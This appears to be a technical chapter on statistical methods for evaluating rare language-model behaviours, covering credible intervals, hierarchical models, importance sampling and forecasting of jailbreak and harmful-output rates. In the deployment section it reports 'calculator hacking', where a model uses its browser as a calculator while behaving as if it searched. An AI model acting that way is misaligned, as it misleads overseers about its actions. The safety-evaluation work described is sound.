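The exact confidence bound and the uniform-prior bound are nearly identical for 300 clean draws, but they mean different things. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that if evaluators repeated the sampling many times, 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. A 95% credible interval, which comes from the posterior, contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. People often mistake a confidence interval for a credible interval.

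Suppose the evaluator later calculates from the weights that a single harmful output has a probability of 0.02. Then p is at least 0.02, and the chance of 300 clean draws was at most about 0.2%. The evaluator computed the confidence interval from 0 to 0.99% correctly, but it is one of the few such intervals that don't contain p. The posterior has to change because the evaluator now knows that p cannot be below 0.02.

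A 95% credible interval isn't guaranteed to contain p 95% of the time for every value of p. If p is 0.8%, a run of 300 draws has no errors 9% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound is then 0.64%, which is too low. The 95% Jeffreys bound therefore holds only 91% of the time for that p. The exact bound with 300 draws is never below 0.99%, so it always holds when p is 0.8%. An evaluator who has to promise a maximum error rate whatever the true p is should therefore prefer the exact bound.

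The two approaches also treat the decision to stop sampling differently. Suppose the first harmful reply comes on the 300th and last draw. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(2, 300) and the upper bound is 1.6%, whether the evaluator had planned to make 300 draws or to stop at the first harmful reply. The exact confidence bound is 1.6% under the first plan and 1.0% under the second, because the two plans make different results possible. As Kher and colleagues note, the posterior stays valid when earlier results determine what to sample next, whereas standard confidence intervals assume a fixed number of draws. An evaluator who uses confidence intervals must therefore record the stopping plan.

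One-sided and two-sided bounds are also easy to confuse. Many statistics programs return a two-sided 95% interval by default, which leaves 2.5% at each end. For 300 clean draws, the upper end of the exact two-sided interval is 1.22%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 0.99%. The bound also depends on the confidence level. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper bound of 5.3 in a million for models that made no errors on one million school maths problems, whereas the rule of three would give 3 in a million. The higher figure matches the upper end of a two-sided 99% interval.

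### Why normal-approximation error bars fail

The most common error bar in language-model evaluation has the form

k/n ± 1.96 · √[(k/n)(1 − k/n) / n]

The normal-approximation interval for p rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. For 300 draws with no occurrences, the formula gives 0 ± 0, as if the evaluator knew p perfectly. For one occurrence in 300, it gives a range from −0.32% to 0.99%, although a probability cannot be negative. The exact two-sided interval for the same data runs from 0.008% to 1.84%.

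The trouble arises partly because the formula uses the observed rate to estimate the margin of error. When chance makes the observed rate too low, the margin also shrinks, just when it should be wide. The possible counts for a rare behaviour are also lopsided, because they can't go below zero but can occasionally be several times the expected number. A symmetric error bar cannot represent this.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew the rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 results, the nominal 95% CLT intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with smaller sets they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. If the observed results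 contain no occurrences, every resample is all zeros, so the interval again has no width.

Two methods did well even with few results: the credible interval from the Beta posterior, and the Wilson interval, which calculates the margin using each candidate value of p instead of the observed rate. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval was wider than necessary on average because it guarantees at least the stated coverage. Bowyer and colleagues explain that it amounts to the Beta credible interval with the uniform prior removed. For 300 clean draws, the exact upper bound comes from Beta(1, 300) and the uniform-prior bound from Beta(1, 301), so they differ only in the third digit.

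The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian intervals, because its main version drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. When the two match, credible intervals have the right coverage on average by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried rates that did not match the prior, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the CLT ones.

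"Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" deliberately avoids naming a fixed threshold. For rare behaviours, a few hundred is far too low. If p is one in 2,000, an evaluator who makes 1,000 draws has a 61% chance of seeing no occurrences, and the CLT then gives an error bar of zero width. The expected number of occurrences, n × p, is a better guide than n alone. When it is only a handful, a Beta or exact interval is safer however large n is, and both take a single line of code.

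### Re-analysing two published success rates

Capability tests often involve long tasks that evaluators can run only a few times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) completed it in 6 of 10.

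The checkpoints have different weights, so each needs its own posterior. Uniform priors give the following results:

| Checkpoint | Completed | Posterior | Mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | Beta(4, 8) | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.83 |

The intervals overlap widely, but overlap is a poor way to compare two rates. Bowyer and colleagues recommend repeatedly drawing a value from each posterior and counting how often one exceeds the other. This gives a probability of 0.90 that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate, or about 0.91 with Jeffreys priors. The size of the improvement is much less certain, with a 95% credible interval for the difference that runs from a fall of about 0.1 to a rise of about 0.6.

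Fisher's exact test, a conventional significance test, seems less favourable. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, chance alone would divide nine successes at least this unevenly in the newer one's favour 18% of the time, which most researchers would call not significant. This does not contradict the 0.90, because the 18% is calculated by assuming equal rates, while the 0.90 is the probability that the newer checkpoint's rate is higher. Bowyer and colleagues cite a proof that the test matches a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors. Here those priors would add one extra success for the older checkpoint and one extra failure for the newer one, which lowers the probability of an improvement from 0.90 to 0.82.

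All of these calculations treat the two rates as unrelated before the test, but the checkpoints are versions of one model. An evaluator who expected them to perform similarly would estimate a smaller gap. However, the counts leave out evidence that AISI has. The earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and a yes-or-no count treats an attempt that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 2. AISI also tested both checkpoints on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one failed to complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier one also had ten attempts, the probability that the newer one is better on that network is 0.95.

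Both posteriors apply only to AISI's test conditions. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget to improve performance. The networks had no active defenders, so even a precise value of p would not give the model's success rate against a well-defended company.

More attempts under the same conditions would quickly settle whether the newer checkpoint is better. If each checkpoint had 40 attempts and the observed rates stayed at 30% and 60%, the probability that the newer one has the higher rate would rise from 0.90 to above 0.99.

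## Many prompts and rare outputs

Most tests contain many prompts, and each prompt has its own event probability. An evaluator can apply the Beta update to each prompt separately, but has to decide how much the results for one prompt count as evidence about the others.

### Separate, pooled and hierarchical estimates

Suppose an evaluator sends five harmful requests to a model 20 times each, and the model complies 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 times. The evaluator could estimate each request's p from its own 20 draws. Alternatively, the evaluator could use full pooling, which treats all 100 draws as if they came from a single p and gives every request the same estimate of about 20%.

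A hierarchical model is a compromise. It gives each request its own p and assumes that these values come from a shared distribution, which the evaluator also estimates from the data. If the shared distribution is a Beta(a, b) with mean m, and each request gets n draws, the observed rates should vary between requests with a variance of

m(1 − m) · [1/n + (1 − 1/n) / (a + b + 1)]

The first term in the brackets comes from random sampling and the second from real differences between the requests. Here m is 0.2. If all five requests had the same p, the variance would be about 0.008. The observed variance is 0.025, so the requests probably do differ. Solving for a + b gives about 8, so the shared distribution is roughly Beta(1.6, 6.4).

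This distribution serves as the prior for each request, so the hierarchical estimate is (1.6 + k) / (8 + 20):

| Compliances in 20 draws | Separate (uniform prior) | Full pooling (uniform prior) | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 20.6% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 20.6% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 31.8% | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| 8 | 40.9% | 20.6% | 34.3% |

Shrinkage, the pull toward the group mean, is stronger when a request has fewer draws. An observed rate of 40% becomes 28% if it comes from 2 compliances in 5 draws, but 39% if it comes from 40 in 100.

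Shrinkage reduces error on average, but it can hide an outlier, which may be the request that matters most for safety. Shrinkage assumes that, before testing, the evaluator had no reason to expect a higher p for one request than for another. If one of the five requests contains a known jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), that request belongs in its own group. Extra draws on any request with a high observed rate also help, because they make its estimate depend less on the rest of the group.

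The calculation above also treats a and b as known, although five requests provide little information about them. A full Bayesian version puts priors on a and b and averages over their posterior, which usually widens the intervals.

### Differences between prompts and ignorance about them

The shared distribution and the posterior for a single request are easy to confuse because both are distributions over p. The shared distribution, Beta(1.6, 6.4), has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which describes how much p varies between requests. For the request with 4 compliances, the posterior is Beta(5.6, 22.4), and its standard deviation of 7 points describes the evaluator's ignorance about p for that request.

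More draws would reduce the 7 points towards zero but would not make the requests more alike. An evaluator who learns which request is coming next can ignore the 13 points, because only the posterior for that request matters. For a new request from the same source, the evaluator can rely only on the shared distribution. Full pooling is badly overconfident here, because its posterior has a standard deviation of only 4 points.

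The standard error of the 20% average compliance rate therefore depends on which requests the evaluator cares about. If only these five matter, it is 3.7 points, and unlimited draws would reduce it to zero. If the five represent a larger population of requests, it is 7.1 points, and unlimited draws would reduce it only to about 6, so the evaluator would need more requests to reduce it further.

In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, compared hierarchical regression models with simpler methods for estimating accuracy in this wider sense. The two approaches gave similar estimates, but well-specified regression models estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. The regression models require more assumptions, though they also provide some ways to check those assumptions.

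### A hierarchical model in practice

Researchers at AISI have published software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by subject area, and subject areas by language model. The software works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, so the shared distribution can be a normal curve.

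In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance is about 66%, midway between the two rates. Luettgau and colleagues consider the plain average an overstatement. But that depends on the purpose, because a user whose work has the same mix of questions as the test would want the 78%.

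The example also shows why the prior on the spread between groups matters. Under this prior, the subject areas would typically differ by around 0.1 in log-odds, but the two estimates differ by 1.8. The thousands of answers easily outweigh the prior here, but with only ten questions in each area, the prior would have pulled the two estimates close together.

Luettgau and colleagues tested AI agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many steps of web searching and reasoning to answer. They ran each of 165 tasks about ten times for every model and setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, as in the five-request example. In such data, the group average is a poor guide to any single task, and the fitted distribution can reflect this. For a task with ten passes in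 ten attempts, a fitted distribution of Beta(0.25, 0.25), which puts most tasks near 0% or 100%, would give an estimate of 98%. Beta(4, 4), which puts most tasks near 50%, would give 78%.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with three simpler methods, including the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. The hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an agent were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. That is useful when each run is expensive, but a stable estimate can still be wrong, since a strong prior also keeps estimates stable.

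In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues advise treating two models as equivalent if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other. This is risky because one interval can contain another only because it comes from fewer tests. For example, the interval for a model that passed 5 of 10 tasks contains the interval for one that passed 50 of 100.

### Averages, thresholds and worst cases

Kher and colleagues keep the posteriors for different prompts independent and leave hierarchical models to future work. They focus mainly on three summaries that an evaluator can calculate from the whole set of posteriors: the mean success rate, the number of prompts with a success rate above a threshold, and the lowest success rate of any prompt.

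To estimate how many prompts have a true pass rate above a threshold, the evaluator finds the posterior probability that each one does. For example, if a model passes 18 of 20 attempts at a prompt and the prior is uniform, the probability that the prompt's true pass rate is above 0.9 is 35%. That prompt therefore adds 0.35 to the expected count. Treating the prompts as independent, each with its own probability, gives the full distribution of the count.

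The researchers tried this on four benchmarks. On GAIA, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, passed 17 of 27 questions in a single run with greedy decoding. After repeated sampling, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was 6. These figures measure different things, because a question with a pass rate of 0.6 will probably pass a single run but isn't counted among the 6. Comparing the means is fairer and shows a smaller gap, with 63% in the greedy run and about 54% in the posterior.

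On MT-Bench, a judge chose between GPT-4o mini's and GPT-4.1 nano's answers to 80 prompts. Each model won about half the time overall, but the judge preferred GPT-4o mini with a probability above 0.75 on 23 prompts and GPT-4.1 nano on about 20 others. A developer could use these per-prompt differences, which the mean doesn't show, to send different prompts to different models.

ALFWorld asks an agent to complete household tasks in a text simulation. GPT-5.4 mini failed 4 of 15 tasks in a greedy run but completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 sampled runs. The fourth benchmark, JailbreakBench, contains 100 harmful requests. Kher and colleagues found a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refuses at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

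The lowest rate is more sensitive to the priors than the other two summaries. With 100 prompts and independent uniform priors, the evaluator expects the worst success rate to be about 1% before seeing any data. Even if the model then passes every prompt in all 50 draws, the median estimate of the worst success rate is only 91%. A hierarchical statistical model would give a higher estimate, because perfect records on 99 prompts are evidence about the hundredth prompt. The JailbreakBench result is too extreme to come from the priors alone, and requires at least one request that the model hardly ever refused in the draws.

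Independent posteriors also let an evaluator choose which prompt to sample next. Kher and colleagues sample the prompt where one more draw is expected to most reduce the variance of the threshold count. At a threshold of 0.9, a question with 18 passes in 20 is a good candidate for another draw, while one with 2 passes in 20 is almost certainly below the threshold and needs no more. Compared with sampling every prompt equally, this method saved 43–44% of the draws on GAIA and ALFWorld and more than half on MT-Bench.

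The method saved almost no draws on JailbreakBench with a threshold of 0.95. The model refused most of the requests nearly every time, but with a uniform prior, an evaluator needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate is above 0.95. Most requests therefore needed about the same number of draws, and equal sampling was already close to the best plan. At a threshold of 0.8, 13 refusals in a row are enough, so the method could concentrate on the few uncertain requests. It saved 54–84% of draws at thresholds of 0.8 or lower.

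### How rare outputs add up over repeated draws

If harmful outputs are rare on every prompt, the number of draws strongly affects what an evaluator finds. When Angell and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with 10,000 draws per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, which was the least safe under greedy decoding.

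The number of draws even changed the ranking of the models, so a count of requests that got harmful replies means little unless the number of draws is given too. With few draws, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 draws per request it gave them to more.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains the shape of such curves. For one prompt, the probability that k independent draws all miss the behaviour is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But earlier studies, which measured how often a model solves a maths problem or is jailbroken at least once in k attempts, found that the average of this probability over many prompts falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law, k^(−b) for some constant b.

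The two patterns are compatible because prompts differ in p. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)^k is then exactly 1 / (k + 1):

| Draws (k) | Chance of no occurrence, one prompt with p = 0.5 | Average chance, p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | 0.0010 |

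After 1,000 draws, nearly all the remaining misses come from prompts with a p of a few in 1,000 or less. An even spread of p always includes a few such prompts, and their share falls only in proportion to 1/k as k grows. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows k^(−b) if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). They also prove that, under mild conditions, no other shape near zero produces the same law. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the exponent is the first parameter, a.

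The data fit this account. On 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests, the miss rate for each prompt fell exponentially with repeated attempts, even where the average miss rate followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than any power law. Jailbreak attempts on that model eventually succeeded for all 159 requests, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the average's fall.

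An evaluator can use this to predict the results of many draws from a smaller number. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the values of p across prompts, as in a hierarchical model, then calculate the average curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the curve directly. However, the fitted distribution relies on assumptions about values of p too small for the draws to measure. After 1,000 draws without an occurrence, a prompt with a p of one in a million looks the same as one with a p of exactly zero. If truncated sampling has made the behaviour impossible on 5% of prompts, the average miss rate will level off at 5% instead of continuing to follow the power law.

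### Importance sampling

Direct sampling is a slow way to measure a small p. If p is one in 10,000, an evaluator who makes 10,000 draws expects one occurrence and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing from a distribution in which the behaviour is more common, then correcting for the change in distribution.

Angell and colleagues take their samples from an altered model that is more prone to harmful output. Let P(x) be the probability of output x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. As before, h(x) is 1 if the judge counts the output and 0 otherwise. With n draws x₁ to xₙ from the altered model, the estimate is

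p̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

The ratio P/q is a weight. If the altered model produces an output 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts for a thousandth. A small example has only three possible outputs:

| Output | Original model, P | Altered model, q | Weight, P/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9990 | 0.5 | not needed |
| Harmful reply A | 0.0006 | 0.4 | 0.0015 |
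| Harmful reply B | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.0040 |

The true p is 0.001. Suppose 100 draws from the altered model give 50 refusals, 40 copies of A and 10 of B. The estimate is (40 × 0.0015 + 10 × 0.0040) / 100 = 0.001, with a standard error of about 0.00012. Direct sampling would need more than 60,000 draws for the same precision.

The method fails if the altered model never produces some of the outputs that make up the event. If it refused half the time, gave reply A the other half and never gave B, the weight for A would be 0.0012 and the estimate would settle at 0.0006, which omits B's probability. Extra draws would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong estimate.

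A very small probability for B is nearly as bad. If the altered model gives B once in 10,000 draws, the weight for B is 4. In 1,000 draws, B has a 90% chance of never appearing, which leaves the estimate near 0.0006. If B appears once, the estimate jumps to about 0.0046. The method is correct on average, but any single estimate is likely to be far off. An evaluator should check whether a few large weights dominate the sum, although this check cannot reveal an output that never appeared.

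In tests on the 313 requests, importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 direct draws with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. These comparisons exclude requests that produced no harmful output in 10,000 direct draws.

Some of their estimates are far smaller than any they could check. The estimate for one request to Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, and for a reworded version it is 1.5 in 1,000. The size of that gap depends on whether the altered model covered the ways in which Phi-4 might comply with the original wording. For the original request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is 0.0. Since full sampling can produce any output, this probably means the altered model produced no harmful reply in the sample. It is weak evidence that Qwen2.5-7B would never produce one.

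Importance sampling also needs the probability of each output under both models, so it cannot be used with hosted models that hide token probabilities. Angell and colleagues had the weights of all five models.

### From test prompts to deployment

A developer also needs to know how often a behaviour will occur across the prompts real users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader measures the rate in real use, so OpenAI can check its predictions.

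With one draw per conversation, this measures the average of p over users' prompts, not how p varies between them.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its predictions of the rates for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. For 9 of 20 categories, they were no better than assuming the previous model's rate would continue, partly because many rates had barely changed.

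The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated and the real environment. A credible interval based on the simulated count would not have accounted for those differences, because it covers only sampling randomness. Simulating more conversations would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error.

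Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%. If the failure doesn't appear, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.

They suggest that future versions could include more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias. This is importance sampling applied to prompts instead of replies, and it has the same weakness. If a new model has abilities that older models lacked, users will send it requests that no old conversation contains, and reweighting the old conversations cannot recover them. The staged search of Eshra and colleagues also finds rare failures, but under an artificial distribution of prompts.

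### Extrapolating to prompts nobody has tested

Another approach is to estimate how p varies across the tested prompts and extend the pattern to a larger number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with the most dangerous prompts in a test. They let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds, so Q(1,000) is roughly the highest p an evaluator would expect to find among 1,000 prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that under certain conditions

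−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d · ln n

where c and d are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values of p in the test and extend it to larger n.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall by a third gives 6.1 for n = 10,000, so Q is 0.2%. For n = 100,000, Q is 1.7%. So even when no prompt in a test seems dangerous, evaluators can use the results to predict that a much larger deployment will include a prompt with a substantial chance of harm.

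The risk can also build up without any single dangerous prompt. If users send one request each, the probability of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 requests with a p of one in 100,000 each, this comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the values of −ln(−ln p), had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method, which uses only the ten highest values.

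For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, because this took much less computation than sampling many replies. That probability is only part of p, since the model could give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled replies to 10,000 prompts and searched them for keywords. The forecasts were more accurate in this test, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

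A forecast based on only ten values is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. The researchers also made no forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test. They think the method would extend to billions of requests, but nobody could check this without running a test of that size.

Angell and colleagues later combined this kind of forecast with their importance-sampling estimates, which count any harmful reply. They produced 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and used 30% of the 7,725 results to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both parts. Predicting the worst case for new requests would be harder.

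Both studies assume that the untested prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. This is reasonable for ordinary users over a short period, but someone trying to obtain harmful instructions will change the request after each refusal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such cases.

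## When one predictive probability is enough

After testing, an evaluator has a second-order distribution over p, but a release decision or a published report often uses only one number. That number is usually the distribution's mean, called the predictive probability. The mean is enough to answer some questions, but relying on it alone gives wrong answers to others.

### A single draw

Suppose the second-order distribution has density f(p). If the evaluator knew p, the probability that the next draw shows the behaviour would be p itself. Since the evaluator doesn't know it, the law of total probability averages over the possible values:

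P(behaviour on the next draw) = ∫ p · f(p) dp = E[p]

The integral from 0 to 1 is the mean of f, so no other feature of f can affect the answer. With a uniform prior and 300 clean draws, f(p) is 301 · (1 − p)^300 and the integral is 1/302. Someone certain that p is 1/302 would give the next draw the same probability. So would someone who assigned probability 1/302 to p being 1 and 301/302 to p being 0. Pearl's *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013, but dating from the 1980s) points out that a bet on a single event cannot reveal which of these beliefs a rational person holds.

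The same is true of any decision that depends on one draw. Suppose using the next reply leads to a loss of 1,000 if it shows the behaviour and no loss otherwise, while discarding it leads to a loss of 5. With a predictive probability of 1/302, the expected loss from using the reply is about 3.3, so using it is better however widely the distribution of f is spread.

Kyburg (2013) argues in *Higher Order Probabilities*, which also dates from the 1980s, that anyone who departs from the mean can be made to lose money for certain. For example, Model B from the first section shows the behaviour either always or never. Suppose an evaluator thinks these two possibilities equally likely but gives the next reply only a 0.4 chance of showing the behaviour. The evaluator would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if p is 1, and would accept 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next reply shows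 the behaviour. Both tickets pay out in the same cases, so a trader who takes the other side of both deals gains 10 cents whatever happens.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, describes a definitive number as the number a person would assign as the probability if they knew it. His example is the failure of nuclear power plants, but p for a fixed language model also fits the description well. Howard argues that logical consistency requires using the mean of the definitive number's distribution as the probability of a single occurrence, and he rejects the median, which some analysts had suggested.

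After 300 clean draws, the median of the posterior is 0.23% and the mean is 0.33%, so the choice between them makes a modest difference here, but it can make a very large one in other cases. If an evaluator is 90% sure that p is 0 and gives the other 10% to p = 0.5, the median is 0 and the mean is 5%. An evaluator who used the median would treat a harmful reply as impossible, despite believing there is a 10% chance that the model produces harmful replies half the time.

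### Conditions for many draws

An evaluator *collapses* the second-order distribution by replacing it with the predictive probability and treating future draws as independent at that rate. Collapse is always harmless for one draw, but most models answer more than one request, and for many draws it is harmless only under certain conditions.

One predictive probability is enough, for example, when losses add up over draws. The expected number of occurrences in N draws is N · E[p], whatever the spread of p, because expected values add even when the draws depend on each other. After 300 draws with no occurrence, the expected number in the next 1,000 is 1,000/302, or about 3.3. If each occurrence costs £50 in staff time, the expected bill is about £166.

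One predictive probability can be enough even when the possible outcomes are very different. In 1,000 draws, model A, with its known p of 0.5, would show the behaviour about 500 times, while model B would show it either 1,000 times or never. If every occurrence costs the same, the expected cost is the same for both models, and a company that could comfortably pay for 1,000 occurrences might reasonably ignore the difference. But the expected count is not enough if the first harmful reply brings a lawsuit and the rest add little cost, or if the staff can handle only 600 cases.

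Collapse also assumes that nobody will change their decision after seeing early draws. Suppose a company earns 1 from every harmless reply and loses 1.1 on every reply that shows the behaviour. With a predictive probability of 0.5, each reply loses 0.05 on average, so the company should not run model A, but it should run model B once. If the reply is harmless, p must be 0, and another 99 replies will earn 99. If it isn't, the company stops. This plan earns 0.5 × 99 − 0.05 = 49.45 on average, even though the first reply has the same predictive probability for both models.

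A general test from the risk analysts Mosleh and Bier is whether the quantity of interest is nonlinear in p. If it has the form c + d · p for constants c and d, its average is c + d · E[p], so the mean of p is enough. Otherwise, the average usually also depends on the spread of p.

| Quantity of interest | As a function of p | Is the mean enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on the next draw | p | Yes |
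| Expected count in N draws | N · p | Yes |
| At least one occurrence in N draws | 1 − (1 − p)^N | Only if N = 1 |
| Behaviour on both of two draws | p² | No |
| Whether p is above 1% | 0 up to 1%, then 1 | No |
| Loss if one can learn p first, then either use the reply (cost L · p) or discard it (cost c) | The smaller of L · p and c | Only if learning p could not change the choice |

The last row explains why learning matters. Each action taken alone has a loss that is a straight line in p, but someone who can choose after learning p faces whichever line is lower, and that path has a bend in it. (How much an evaluator should pay for further tests is a separate calculation.)

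### When the spread is too small to matter

Even a nonlinear quantity is safe to collapse if the evaluator knows p precisely enough for the planned number of uses. Let m be the mean of p. When m is small, the chance of no occurrence in N draws is approximately

E[(1 − p)^N] ≈ (1 − m)^N · [1 + N² · Var(p) / 2]

provided the correction in the brackets is small. The evaluator can therefore multiply N by the standard deviation of p. If the product is well below 1, collapse hardly changes the chance of no occurrence.

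After 300 clean draws, the standard deviation of p is 0.0033. Multiplying it by ten uses gives 0.033. The full posterior gives a 3.22% chance of at least one occurrence and the collapsed calculation gives 3.26%, a negligible difference. For 1,000 uses the product is 3.3, so the check fails.

With a larger test, one probability is enough for more uses. If 1,000 of 300,000 draws show the behaviour, the posterior mean is again about 0.33%, but the standard deviation is only 0.0001. Multiplying that standard deviation by 1,000 uses gives about 0.1. The chance of no occurrence in those uses is 3.56% under the full posterior and 3.54% when the posterior is replaced by its mean.

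For a rare behaviour, a uniform prior and k occurrences in n test draws give the behaviour's probability a posterior standard deviation of about √(k + 1) / n. If the behaviour never occurs in the test, this is about 1/n, and multiplying it by the number of planned uses, N, gives roughly N/n. The evaluator can then safely use one predictive probability only if N is much smaller than n.

This check covers only the chance of no occurrence. For the ten uses above, the chance of two or more occurrences is 0.093% under the full posterior but 0.048% after collapse, which is too low by almost a factor of two. The full posterior gives a higher chance because one occurrence is evidence for a higher p, which makes another more likely. An evaluator who cares about repeated failures should calculate their probability both ways before relying on the mean.

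### The claim that second-order probabilities add nothing

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers disagreed about whether one probability could adequately represent uncertainty. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued for ordinary probability over several newer systems, including fuzzy logic. Some opponents objected that a single probability doesn't show how accurately anyone knows it. Cheeseman replied that a decision-maker reaches "exactly the same decision" with a single value as with a whole distribution over it. He compared this to mechanics, where a calculation can replace a complicated body with a single mass at its centre of gravity.

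Cheeseman also described a case where one probability is not enough. Suppose a black box prints decimal digits, and an observer has to give the probability that the next digit is 7. Before seeing any output, the observer answers 0.1. After 10,000 digits in no noticeable order, with 1,000 of each, the answer is still 0.1. But the standard deviation of that probability has shrunk from something large to about 0.003, so the observer no longer expects more digits to change the answer. Cheeseman concluded that one number is enough unless the decision-maker can gather more evidence, in which case they also need a measure of how informative that evidence would be.

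His exception covers learning but not losses that grow faster than the count. The claim also fails for repeated actions with catastrophic outcomes, even when nobody can learn anything.

Kyburg made a more general argument. Let i label the candidate probability functions, let w label the possible outcomes, and let U(A, w) be the value of taking action A when the outcome is w. The expected value of A is then

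Σ PP(i) · Pᵢ(w) · U(A, w)

where the sum runs over every i and w, and PP(i) is the second-order probability of candidate i. The product PP(i) · Pᵢ(w) is just the joint probability of i and w together. Kyburg concluded that a single joint distribution does everything a second level could do, and that second-order probabilities have "nothing to contribute conceptually".

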